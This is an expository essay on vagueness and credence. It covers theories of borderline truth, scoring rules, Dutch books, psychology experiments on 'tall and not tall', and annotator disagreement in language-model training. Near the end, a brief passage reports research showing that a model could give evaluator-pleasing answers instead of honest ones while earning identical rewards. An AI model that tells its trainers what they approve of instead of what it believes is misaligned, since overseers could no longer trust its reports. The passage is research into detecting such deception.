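Schiffer hoped to define a borderline case as one that could produce this kind of belief in someone with ideal information. Wright objects that a neurological disorder might produce the same kind of belief about whether it will snow tomorrow. Schiffer could require that the belief come from the person's concept, such as the concept of baldness, but then the vagueness seems to lie in the concept, and the belief is only its effect. Wright's objection matters for designers too, because if a network's numbers for snow and wind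 failed to multiply as they should, we would look for a bug rather than conclude that "snow" is vague.

### Low confidence in both

Hartry Field thinks that a middling credence doesn't distinguish a fact nobody can discover from a question with no factual answer. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field, 2000) compares a moderately rich man called Joe with the inside of a black hole. Physics may prevent us from ever learning certain details of the interior, but we still suppose there is a fact about them, and it makes sense to wonder what it is. Once we know everything about Joe's finances, wondering whether he is *really* rich seems misguided. Field finds it "beyond belief" that the two questions are alike.

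His solution is to let confidence in a statement and in its negation sum to less than 1. In the model that Dietz reconstructs from Field's work, the shortfall is the probability that the statement is indefinite:

P(it is indefinite whether A) = 1 − P(A) − P(not A)

For the 50 million storm, the system assigns probability 0 to each of "the damage was major" and "the damage was not major", and probability 1 to the matter being indefinite. It still assigns probability 1 to "the damage was major or it was not".

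Dietz illustrates what is unusual about Field's model with two statements about a coin, "It lands heads on the next flip" and "It is green". Under the ordinary laws of probability, both could have a probability of 0.5 even if it is certain that the first is a definite matter and the second is not. A system that follows those laws needs a further statement to record the difference. In Field's model, the difference already shows in the credences for the original statements, since heads and tails get 0.5 each while "green" and "not green" get 0 each. Dietz also proves that, given a fairly weak logic for "definitely", credences in the model obey the ordinary laws exactly when the person treats every statement as definite.

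But he doubts that any natural account of belief explains why confidence should have this structure. Without such an account, the low numbers describe Field's view that inquiry is pointless but do not explain it. They also fit badly with how people respond to a sorites series. According to Wright, confidence weakens gradually until people are drawn equally to both verdicts, and then confidence in the opposite verdict builds up. In Field's model, a system certain that the borderline range runs from 40 to 60 million would give "major" a confidence of 0 at 59 million and 1 at 60 million. Uncertainty about the edges of the range would smooth out the jump, but at 50 million the system would still firmly reject both verdicts, whereas Wright describes people as drawn to both.

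### Degrees and doubt together

MacFarlane's own proposal, in "Fuzzy Epistemicism" (2010), keeps degrees of truth and adds ignorance about what they are. The reporter who thought degrees of 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely has this ignorance, while someone certain of 0.6 does not, although both have an expected truth value of 0.6. Williams notes in *Probability and nonclassical logic* (2013) that MacFarlane represents such states with graphs, called credence profiles, instead of single numbers. The reporter's graph would split credence equally between 0.4 and 0.8, and the other person's would put it all at 0.6.

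This view can describe someone who half accepts a statement and also suspects that she has misjudged it, which is hard to do with either epistemicism or an ordinary degree theory. But she can only have misjudged the statement if there is a correct degree, so the view faces the hardest problem of each theory.

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, suspects that there is no systematic answer, contrary to what all these proposals assume, and that no theory of vagueness will give a uniform account of how strongly to believe borderline statements. A system built on this view would report the cost, say that it is a borderline case of "major", and give no probability.

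### What a score rewards

A system trained to minimize a penalty has to give a number, and the penalty determines which one. A common choice is squared error. If the system reports *r* and the truth counts as *v*, the penalty is (*r* − *v*)². When *v* is uncertain and has an average of *m*, the expected penalty is

(*r* − *m*)² + the average of (*v* − *m*)²

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* = *m*, so the best report is the average of whatever counts as the truth. The table applies this to damage of exactly 50 million.

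| What counts as the truth | Best report for "major" | Best report for "not major" | Expected penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden cutoff, equally likely to be above or below | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Degree of truth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A gap, scored as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both true and false, scored as 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row gives the view of logicians who accept some contradictions as true. The perfect scores in the lower three rows are not a reason to prefer them. A designer who scores gaps as 0 has decided the right answer in advance, so a system that learns to give that answer has learned nothing about "major". The Scientist AI can use only the first row, because its variables are all either true or false.

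The designer could also drop borderline cases from the scoring, as a prediction market does when it voids a disputed question. The earlier prior put 0.5 on damage below 40 million, 0.3 on the borderline range and 0.2 on damage of 60 million or more. If borderline cases count as 0, the best reports are 0.2 for "major" and 0.5 for "not major". If the designer drops them, the best reports are 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. These sum to 1, so they don't show that a borderline case was possible. Once the survey puts the damage at 50 million, the case is dropped and every report scores equally well.

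A system might instead be unsure which row is correct. If it assigns probability 0.4 to the hidden cutoff, 0.3 to the degree and 0.3 to the gap, its best report for the statement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35, and its best report for the statement's negation is the same. This treats the choice between theories as a question of fact. If the choice is only a scoring convention, the designer can tell the system which theory applies.

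### Avoiding a sure loss

Dutch book arguments also depend on what counts as the truth. Suppose a $100 bet on a borderline statement pays nothing. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in "major" and 0.5 in "not major" will pay $50 for a bet on each, and at 50 million, where both statements are borderline, she loses the whole $100. If bets instead pay in proportion to the degree of truth, someone with a credence of 0 in both will give both bets away and then owe $50 on each.

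The usual proof that credences must add up relies on a similar assumption, that an "or" statement is false whenever neither of its parts is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* considers two statements that cannot both be true. If a person's credence in "one or the other" differs from the sum of her credences in the two, a bookmaker can combine bets so that she loses whichever of them is true, and also if neither is. A supervaluationist with credences of 0 in "major", 0 in "not major" and 1 in "major or not major" is not certain to lose, because on her view the "or" statement is true at 50 million although neither part is. She then gets back the $100 she paid for the bet on the "or" statement, owes nothing on the other two, and breaks even.

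*A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris 2001) proves a general result that covers these cases. For each way the world might be, there is a list of what a bet on each statement would pay, as a share of the prize. A person avoids a sure loss exactly when her credences are a weighted average of these lists, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If payments follow classical logic, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the averages are ordinary probabilities. If borderline statements pay half, the averages are expected truth values of the kind Smith recommends. If supertrue statements pay 1 and all others pay 0, the averages are belief functions, which allow Field's credence of 0 in both a borderline statement and its negation.

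Williams obtained a parallel result about accuracy in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012). If a person's credences are not a weighted average of this kind, some other set of credences is closer to the truth however the world turns out. The person from the first Dutch book, with 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation, is an example. If the statement is true, her total squared error is 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.1525, whereas credences of 0.725 and 0.275 would have given 0.15125. If it is false, the totals are 1.0525 and 1.05125 respectively. In *Generalized Probabilism*, from the same year, Williams examined how the two results are related. For squared error they are essentially the same.

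Both results rest on disputable assumptions, including that every borderline statement counts for a definite number from 0 to 1. The philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that a statement without a truth value gives any guidance about what to believe. The betting argument also needs people who will buy or sell at the price their credence sets, and the accuracy argument needs a suitable measure of error. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends another argument for probability, the statistician Dennis Lindley's, to logics whose ideal credences are all 0 or 1. It concludes that credences can escape the accuracy objection only if a standard conversion turns them into probabilities of the appropriate kind.

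The two arguments can conflict. Williams imagines that half-confidence is the ideal attitude to a borderline statement but that a bet on it pays nothing. A predictor with a credence of 0.5 in "The damage was major and it was not" might then be perfectly accurate and still be certain to lose money. To prevent this, the designer must use the same number for payments as for accuracy, but neither result determines what that number should be.

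### Two storms at 0.5

The cutoff model gives 0.5 both for the storm that cost 50 million and for a second storm that cost either 70 or 30 million, with equal probability. The supervaluationist bounds, however, are 0 to 1 for the first storm and exactly 0.5 for the second. Field's numbers also differ between the storms, since the statement and its negation each get 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

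A survey of the second storm would cut the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0. For the first storm, only evidence about the word "major" could still matter. If the system had more to learn about the word, new texts might show that speakers are a little stricter than it thought, and an epistemicist would then lower the probability from 0.5 to perhaps 0.45. If Williamson is right that the cutoff is unknowable, more texts would never move the probability to 0 or 1. A degree theorist who is already sure of the degree has nothing more to learn.

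The theories differ more sharply over how to update when a source that cannot be wrong reports that the damage *was* major. In the cutoff model, this rules out every cutoff above 50 million, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 1. For degrees of truth, Williams describes a rule that multiplies the probability of each possibility by the degree to which the new information is true there, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Milne, in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, argues that this is the only sensible way to define conditional probability in such logics. With the cost fixed at 50 million there is only one possibility, so rescaling cancels the multiplication and the credence stays at 0.5. If the cost were equally likely to be 55 or 30 million, the rule would exclude 30 million and the credence would rise from 0.375 to 0.75, the degree of truth at 55 million.

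So a system could learn that a statement holds and remain only half confident of it. The general result, which Williams calls surprising, also means that the cutoff model and a degree theory can give the same initial numbers but different ones after an update, so a designer's choice between them can change the output as well as its label.

### A range, or a number with no exact value?

Reporting 0 to 1 for the first storm would distinguish it from the second, but people also use ranges for ordinary ignorance. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion. Many philosophers would say that our credence in drawing a blue ball should be the range from 0 to 0.7. If a trustworthy friend says that there are between 30 and 60 blue balls, the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.6. If the urn's contents were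 completely unknown, the range would be 0 to 1, the same as for the storm, and a user who saw only the range couldn't tell whether more information would narrow it.

Lyon also distinguishes two reasons for giving a range. A person may have an exact credence but be unable to say what it is, or the credence itself may have no exact value. In the second case, a range with sharp ends is also falsely precise. Lyon compares such credences to clouds, which have no exact edge, and treats single numbers and ranges as two imperfect models of the same state. Combining the models led to a hypothesis about how to pool many people's credences more accurately, and Lyon reports evidence for it.

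Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, considers your confidence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No number, exact to the millionth decimal place and beyond, is uniquely the right measure of that confidence. The statement is about as precise as everyday statements get, so the vagueness is in "your confidence". Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, proposes that the word "credence" is vague and applies supervaluationism to it, so that a claim about someone's credence is true if it holds on every admissible way of making the word exact.

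This may help with the philosopher Adam Elga's well-known objection to ranges. One bet wins $15 if a statement is true and loses $10 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but a person whose credence is a wide range seems free to refuse first one and then the other. Roberts (2013) argues that the objection fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness. A short calculation suggests one way this could work. The first bet is worth taking at any exact credence above 0.4, and the second at any exact credence below 0.6. At least one bet is therefore worth taking at every exact credence, so it is supertrue that she should not refuse both, even if nothing settles which one she should take.

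Elga's pair of bets no longer guarantees a gain if the statement is "The damage was major" and the storm damage was 50 million. If a bet on a borderline statement counts as lost, both bets lose and whoever took them is $20 poorer. Vague credences and vague statements are therefore separate problems. A program that stores 0.5 for the storm statement has an exact credence in a vague statement, and making the number less exact would not convey the vagueness of "major" any better.

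### Calibration when nothing will settle the statement

When only the cost is uncertain, we can check calibration by counting. Suppose each of 1,000 storms independently has an equal chance of costing 70 million or 30 million. The system assigns "The damage was major" a probability of 0.5 for every storm, and after the surveys we find that about 500 of them did major damage.

Now suppose that 1,000 storms each cost exactly 50 million, and the system again reports 0.5 for each one. If there is a hidden cutoff, all the storms share it, so either all 1,000 did major damage or none did. Someone who could look up the cutoff would therefore find a rate of 0 or 1, not one half. An epistemicist can still hope for calibration across many different words, because about half of a large collection of unrelated borderline statements at 0.5 might be true, but her own theory implies that nobody can check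 this.

The other theories provide no rate of truth to compare with the reports. A degree theorist could use the average degree of truth instead, but would first need an independent way to measure degrees. If the scoring rule counts statements that are neither true nor false as 0, it guarantees that a system that always reports 0 for known borderline cases is perfectly calibrated.

Some related statements can be checked. Before a survey, a system might give a probability of 0.3 to the cost falling between 40 and 60 million, and it is well calibrated if the cost falls in that range for about 30 percent of the storms given that probability. It can also predict what share of speakers will call damage of 50 million major, which a poll can check. A designer could have a panel rule on each storm, giving every statement a definite outcome. The system would then be calibrated to the panel's rulings,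 and its 0.5 would be the probability that the panel calls the damage major.

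## How do people judge borderline cases?

If pollsters asked whether damage of 50 million dollars is major, people would give different answers, and some would change theirs if asked again a month later. To predict such polls, a system needs estimates of how much people differ and how much each person's answers change over time. Psychologists have measured both, mostly with categories such as "furniture" and adjectives such as "tall".

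### Disagreement and changes of mind

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they stuck to those answers. They disagreed about things like bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

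*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17 percent of the answers differed from the majority's and 12 percent changed over the month between sessions. It also reports figures of 19 and 10 percent from a 2006 replication.

Together, the two percentages rule out two simple models of how people answer. Suppose 66 percent of people call damage of 50 million major. If everyone had a fixed cutoff, nobody would change their answer when asked again. If each answer were instead a fresh random draw with a 66 percent chance of "yes", then 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or about 45 percent of people, would change theirs. Fresh draws always make changes at least as common as minority answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that changes were less common than minority answers, so people must differ from one another in lasting ways. But people did change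 some answers, so a model that gives each speaker one permanent cutoff is also wrong.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets without clear boundaries. Their data fit equally well with a cutoff that varies between people and from month to month. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalyzed the data and found that the chance of people putting an item in a category followed a curve based on its typicality, with systematic deviations. He traced some of these deviations to unfamiliar items, which distorted the typicality ratings. A system that used such ratings to measure similarity would have the same distortion.

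When someone changes their mind about whether hiking is a sport, they may have changed how much effort they think a sport requires, or they may have started judging by competition instead of effort. Verheyen, White and Égré tried to distinguish these explanations by asking 60 Leuven students to judge 132 items in six categories, twice, a month apart. The students changed 16 percent of their answers about fish, sports and tools, and 19 percent of those about improvised categories such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items, including goldfish, tennis and hammer, got the same answer from every student both times.

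A statistical model then sorted the students in each session into two groups that favored different items. Seventy-three percent of the students switched groups for at least one category. The researchers warn that this probably overstates how common switching is, because they chose categories where people were known to use different criteria. Still, a reporter might judge one storm by its cost and the next by its deaths. A system that represented her judgments with only a dollar cutoff would wrongly treat this as a change in the cutoff.

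### The shortest tall man

Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, asked some Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall", and others for the greatest height that makes it false. They also tested other words, and 652 students took part in these studies in all. A further study used expressions with an exact boundary that the students were unlikely to know, such as "at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians". The table gives average answers from one of the first studies, with 108 students, and from the further study, with 85.

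| Expression | Lowest value where it applies | Highest value where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tall man | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm |
| Old person | 76.6 years | 62.3 years |
| Long film | 165.2 minutes | 122.0 minutes |
| Man of at least average height | 171.5 cm | 150.5 cm |
| Adult of at least average age | 55.7 years | 35.8 years |
| Film of at least average length | 131.1 minutes | 83.7 minutes |

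The students left a gap every time. Bonini and colleagues, who included Williamson, concluded that people treat "tall" as a word with a sharp boundary whose location they don't know. On this explanation, people would rather withhold a word that applies than use one that doesn't, so they avoid both "tall" and "not tall" near the boundary. Lassiter's cooperative speaker, who stays silent about damage between 42 and 58 million, would also leave a gap.

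The last three rows show that ignorance alone can produce a gap in people's answers. But a supervaluationist also predicts the first three rows, since "tall" is supertrue only above the borderline range and superfalse only below it. The results are clearer evidence against the view that a statement is true if at least one precisification makes it true. On that view, "tall" would be both true and false throughout the borderline range, so the two answers should overlap.

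Bonini and colleagues rejected truth-value gaps partly because people are not aware of any sharp edges to such gaps. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) reply that people are not aware of a sharp hidden cutoff either.

The wording of the questions may also have widened the gaps. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, point out that the students had to fill in a height at or above which any man can truly be called "tall". Someone who thinks tallness starts at 170 cm could truthfully write 180, or even 500. The question also presupposes that there is a smallest height that counts as tall, and on Williamson's own theory nobody is justified in naming it.

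Serchuk and colleagues gave 283 Canadian students the original questions about vague words in English, and gave another 158 a version that asked only for the smallest or greatest value. The results from the revised version were very different and did not support the original conclusions. Some students left the revised questions blank or wrote that they were absurd.

### "Tall and not tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall. The students marked four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". These are the results for the man in the middle, who was 5 feet 11 inches:

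| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

In classical logic, anyone who calls "He is tall" false should call "He is not tall" true. But 44.7 percent of people called the first sentence false, and only 25.0 percent called the second true. An epistemicist could say that people cautiously reject whatever they are unsure of, but "can't tell" was a more cautious answer and few chose it. People should also have readily rejected "He is tall and not tall", which epistemicists consider certainly false.

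Supervaluationism explains the first two rows better, because neither statement is supertrue of a borderline man. It explains the other two rows poorly, because both statements are false on every precisification. The cutoff model and Edgington's verities also give those two statements 0.

Zadeh's minimum rule allows "tall and not tall" to be half true, which philosophers usually count against it. But the rule never makes an "and" statement truer than either of its parts, and here more people accepted "tall and not tall" than accepted "not tall". No other fuzzy or probabilistic rule for "and" allows that either. Of the 34 students who accepted the contradiction, 11 had called both parts false, 19 had called one part true and the other false, and only one had called both true.

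The minimum rule does better on sentences that are not contradictory. Cremers and Kalvelyte asked people whether a vague word applied to each of several individuals, and then about sentences that generalized over them. The fuzzy logic with the minimum rule predicted the answers best of the three main fuzzy logics. Suppose three storms cost 45, 50 and 55 million, and "major" applies to them to degrees 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For "All three storms did major damage", the minimum rule gives 0.25, multiplication gives 0.09 and Łukasiewicz's rule gives 0. The cutoff model also gives 0.25, because the sentence is true exactly when the cutoff is at or below 45 million. Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that the minimum rule and a probabilistic form of epistemicism agree on all the sentences they tested, so their experiment cannot distinguish degrees of truth from hidden cutoffs.

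### Do hearers reinterpret the contradiction?

Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people look for a reading on which the sentence is informative. In their account, "tall" can mean tall by every acceptable cutoff or tall by at least one. Suppose the acceptable cutoffs are 177, 180 and 182 cm, and a man is 179 cm tall. Hearers prefer the stricter reading, "tall by every cutoff", so they reject "He is tall". They also reject "He is not tall", which they take to mean that he is not tall by any cutoff. Nobody can be tall by every cutoff and also by none, so hearers instead take "He is tall and not tall" to mean "tall by some cutoff and not tall by another", which is true of him.

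"Neither tall nor not tall" fits the same man, since he does not meet every cutoff for "tall" but does not miss every cutoff either. This would explain why 22 of the 41 students who accepted "neither" also accepted "tall and not tall".

The account exactly predicts the answers of the 11 students who rejected both parts and accepted the whole. By itself, it doesn't predict the answers of the 19 who called one part true. They might have used the less demanding reading for one of the simple statements, but the account doesn't explain why they would.

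Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, measured how strongly people agree with sentences like "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square." Ripley showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square on a screen, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). Some rated the sentence above, and others rated the shorter "The circle both is and isn't near the square" or one of two "neither" versions.

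The average rating peaked at 4.1, close to the middle of the scale, where the minimum rule would put a half-truth. But the average is misleading because students disagreed about which pairs were borderline. If three people each give 7 to a different pair and 1 to the other two, every pair averages 3, even though each person fully agreed with the contradiction once. Ripley therefore looked at each student's highest rating. These averaged 5.3, and more than half were 6 or 7. About half the students gave ratings that rose to a peak somewhere between the ends and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions should.

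A degree theorist could say that a rating of 7 sometimes expresses firm agreement that a sentence is half true. Ripley notes that the theorist would then need another way to measure degrees of truth.

The shorter sentences test whether "near" changes its meaning partway through. Someone who says "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you" can mean a different person by each "you". She can't do this with "Mona sees you, and Louie does too", because "you" occurs only once. If "near" shifted in the same way, people should have agreed less with "both is and isn't near" than with the longer sentences, but Ripley found no significant difference.

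This is a problem for the formal version of Alxatib and Pelletier's account, in which hearers read "tall" less strictly in the first half of the sentence than in the second. They can avoid it by saying that hearers relax the whole claims "is near" and "isn't near" rather than the word "near" itself.

One of the two explanations Ripley considers most plausible is that "near" keeps its meaning, but people apply a different standard to each half of the contradiction. Random changes in the standard would not explain the results. If someone accepts "tall" with probability p and "not tall" with probability 1 − p, and uses a fresh standard for each, she accepts both with probability p × (1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. In Alxatib and Pelletier's experiment, 44.7 percent of participants accepted the contradiction. People would therefore have to adjust their standard to suit the sentence, which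 comes close to reinterpreting it. In 2017, Égré developed a model that combines noisy impressions of size with a standard that can move, and used it to derive how often people accept "tall and not tall" compared with its parts.

The other explanation is that borderline contradictions are true, a view Ripley defends elsewhere. Defenders of this view have to explain why people did not agree more strongly. Ripley suggests that Western culture discourages contradiction, and cites a study in which Chinese participants accepted "It's raining and it's not raining" in a borderline case more readily than Canadians did. But he grants that the difference could equally come from a norm in China that favors contradictions. Alxatib and Pelletier's results are another difficulty. If "tall and not tall" is true because both parts are true, it is odd that only one of the 34 students who accepted it called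 both parts true. A defender could say that the parts are also false, and that the students had to choose one answer. But the whole sentence would then also be both true and false, and these students still accepted it.

Epistemicists can say that the students made a mistake, but they have to explain why the mistakes cluster around borderline cases. Ripley found no existing theory of such mistakes that predicts this.

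### The order of the questions

In a forced march, people's verdicts may depend on where they start. Suppose someone moving down from 60 million keeps saying "major" until 47 million, but moving up from 40 million doesn't say it until 53 million. Psychologists call this persistence of the earlier verdict hysteresis. We would expect it if people are reluctant to change their answer over a tiny difference. Serchuk and colleagues mention that the philosopher Diana Raffman found hysteresis in judgements of color.

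*Tolerance effect in categorisation with vague predicates* (2013) reports an experiment with series such as tomatoes running from red to orange. The findings suggest a negative effect of tolerance. The evidence is too mixed to say that people generally stick with their first judgement.

If order matters, each answer depends partly on the question before it. A system might learn a different cutoff for "major" from a panel that worked down a list of storms than from a panel that worked up the list. The simplest precaution is to show each panel member the storms in a random order, as Alxatib and Pelletier did with their statements.

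### Who is speaking

Some differences between people are predictable. Verheyen, Dewil and Égré (2018), in *Subjectivity in gradable adjectives*, found that people tend to judge others by comparison with themselves. Taller people required a greater height before they called someone "tall", and heavier people required a greater weight for "heavy". So if a tall witness and a short witness each describe a suspect as tall, the tall witness's description is evidence of a greater height. A communication act records its source, so a system that knows enough about the speaker can adjust for this.

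Stable disagreement can also occur without vagueness. Verheyen and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone with a form of color blindness who confuses reds and greens. She and a person with ordinary vision may categorize the same light differently without either feeling any doubt. A poll would show a split even though no respondent found the case unclear. Repeating the question helps identify such cases, because people who see the light differently will keep giving the same answers, while people who are unsure may change theirs.

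### From what people accept to what is true

People's answers in an experiment depend on more than what they know about their language. Ripley compares the students' possible reluctance to accept contradictions to the effect of the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. People who have learned that rule may reject "Which table did you leave the book on?" even though it is grammatical.

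The answers people can choose from matter too. Alxatib and Pelletier point out that "can't tell" might mean that a statement has no truth value or that the person doesn't know which value it has. They also report that Serchuk and colleagues got different verdicts for two ways of denying that a borderline man is tall. People called "It is not the case that he is tall" true, but put "He is not tall" in the category "something other than 'true' or 'false'". A system that stores both sentences as the same negation could not predict this difference.

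A model of speakers has to predict all these habits, whether or not they match the truth. The fact that 46.1 percent of people called the man tall does not make the statement 0.461 true or give it a 0.461 probability of being true. If usage fixes what "tall" means, their verdicts are evidence about its meaning, but theories of vagueness disagree about how to get from those verdicts to a truth value.

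A system can still learn a lot about the world from sentences that it can't count as true. Suppose a reporter writes "The damage was and wasn't major". If the Scientist AI takes her literally, the factual latent for her claim is a contradiction, which has probability 0 whatever the storm cost and so can't help explain why she wrote it. But suppose reporters write such a sentence about 10 percent of borderline storms and 0.5 percent of all others. With the earlier prior of 0.3 that the storm was borderline, her sentence raises that probability to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.0035), or about 0.9.

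## How do language models handle vague statements and disputed labels?

Language models also learn from people's verdicts on borderline cases. Developers pay annotators to label examples, for instance by marking whether a post is hateful, and then train a model to reproduce the labels. Suppose 100 annotators all know that a storm cost exactly 50 million dollars, and 60 of them label the damage "major". The developer has to decide what the model should learn from the split.

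### One true label or a spread of answers

One family of methods assumes that every item has a single true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. In the classic version, from 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene estimated patients' true conditions from doctors' conflicting assessments. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each annotator errs. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

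Suppose each annotator independently gives the true label 60 percent of the time, and both labels start out equally likely. Each vote for "major" multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. With 60 votes for and 40 against, the odds are 1.5²⁰, about 3,300 to 1, and the probability of "major" is 0.9997. If annotators were right only 55 percent of the time, it would still be 0.98. Six votes out of 10 is also a 60 percent majority, but at the original accuracy it gives a probability of only 0.69, so the near certainty comes from the number of annotators.

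The other family of methods trains the model on the spread of annotators' answers. The model's target for the storm is 0.6, and more annotators would only make that figure more exact.

Dawid and Skene's assumption is right when annotators have an imperfect view of a definite fact and make independent mistakes, for example when they judge from blurred photographs whether a river reached a bridge. With "major", all 100 annotators know the cost, and the 40 who said no may have higher cutoffs. The method would treat them as mistaken and give a consistently strict speaker a high error rate. An epistemicist agrees that one side is mistaken, but the calculation also depends on the mistakes being independent, and people learn how to use "major" from one another.

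Careless mistakes by annotators distort training on the spread of their answers. If annotators press the wrong button 10 percent of the time, the model learns a probability of 0.9 that a 2 billion dollar storm caused major damage, even though the damage was plainly major. The same mistakes also pull contested items toward one half. If 62.5 percent of annotators considered another storm's damage major, the recorded share would be 0.6, since 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6.

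Separating carelessness from real differences is difficult. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "John doesn't know Mary" seems to contradict "John likes Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. They trace disagreement to ambiguous text, incomplete instructions and annotators' habits, and report that no established method tells these apart. They also object that a spread of labels doesn't explain why people disagree. They propose that a system detect an ambiguous text, identify the type of ambiguity, write out each reading, and judge each one separately. The John and Mary example needs only two readings, but a vague word like "major" would need one for every possible cutoff, so the spread of answers remains useful for vague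 words.

### Can a model predict the spread?

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams built systems to predict how annotators disagree about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Teams could predict the share of annotators who would give each label, the label each individual annotator would give, or both. For irony, the score for predicted shares was the sum of the errors on the two possible answers, so a perfect prediction scores 0. A system that gives 100% to the majority answer for the 60–40 storm scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

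The best system averaged 0.42 on irony, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that gave every item the most common spread, so its estimate of the share of "ironic" answers was off by roughly 0.21 on average. When predicting individuals' answers, it was wrong 29 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common label. The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's answer first and computed the shares from those predictions. This resembles the model that gives every speaker her own cutoff. Including an annotator's earlier answers improved the overall winner's predictions a lot, while including her age or gender made almost no difference. However, every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well these systems would predict a reporter absent from that data.

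A developer can ask a language model without such training what share of annotators would say yes, or ask it many times for the most likely answer and count how often it says yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On contested items, asking for the share came closer to the human answers in 98 percent of comparisons.

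Even so, the models did poorly on those items. Between one third and two thirds of annotators had said yes to each, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have been wrong by at most 0.17. The models' error, averaged over different model sizes, was between 0.19 and 0.29 for every dataset and prompt style. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of human answers had an error below 0.17 on four of the five datasets. The comparison favors the program that always answers 0.5, because it leaves out the items where people agree and that program would fail, but it shows how far the models were from recognizing an even split.

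Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18 percent of comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of outputs where the two types differed. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the instructions the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. These were DeepSeek models from around the start of 2025, and later models may behave differently.

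Developers can also skip the question and read the probability a model gives each possible answer. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) reports that training on human feedback makes these probabilities "spiky", with nearly all the weight on a few options. The probabilities can still indicate how much people agree. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) grouped items by how concentrated a model's probabilities were. In a dataset about bias in news sentences, human agreement rose with concentration for two models, but the pattern was weaker and less regular for a third.

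Matching the human spread is also different from being well calibrated. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can be completely confident of the majority label, and right about it, yet miss that 40 percent of people disagree. For the 50 million storm, the probability that most annotators say "major" is 1, and the probability that a randomly chosen annotator does is 0.6. A developer who asks a model for "the probability" has to specify which one to report.

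### Looking for truth inside the model

A model may also give the answers its trainers would approve of, regardless of what it has learned about the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training that relies only on feedback about a system's behavior cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that predicts which answers evaluators would rate as true can earn the same rewards as an honest one. According to the paper, the result also covers systems that are not agents, such as the Scientist AI. For borderline statements, correct feedback is hard even to define, because evaluators who know all the facts still disagree.

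Some researchers therefore look for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a statement is true. In a 2023 method by Collin Burns and colleagues, the probe learns without labels. It gives a statement the probability *p* and its negation the probability *q*, and training minimizes

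(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when *p* and *q* sum to 1, and the second is zero when at least one of them is 0. For "The damage was major", the answers 1 and 0 get no penalty, 0.5 and 0.5 get a penalty of 0.25, and Field's 0 and 0 get a penalty of 1. Training thus favors a definite verdict even on the 50 million storm. Requiring *p* and *q* to sum to 1 is compatible with a hidden cutoff, with Edgington's verities and with ordinary degrees of truth, but the second term penalizes intermediate values under any of these views.

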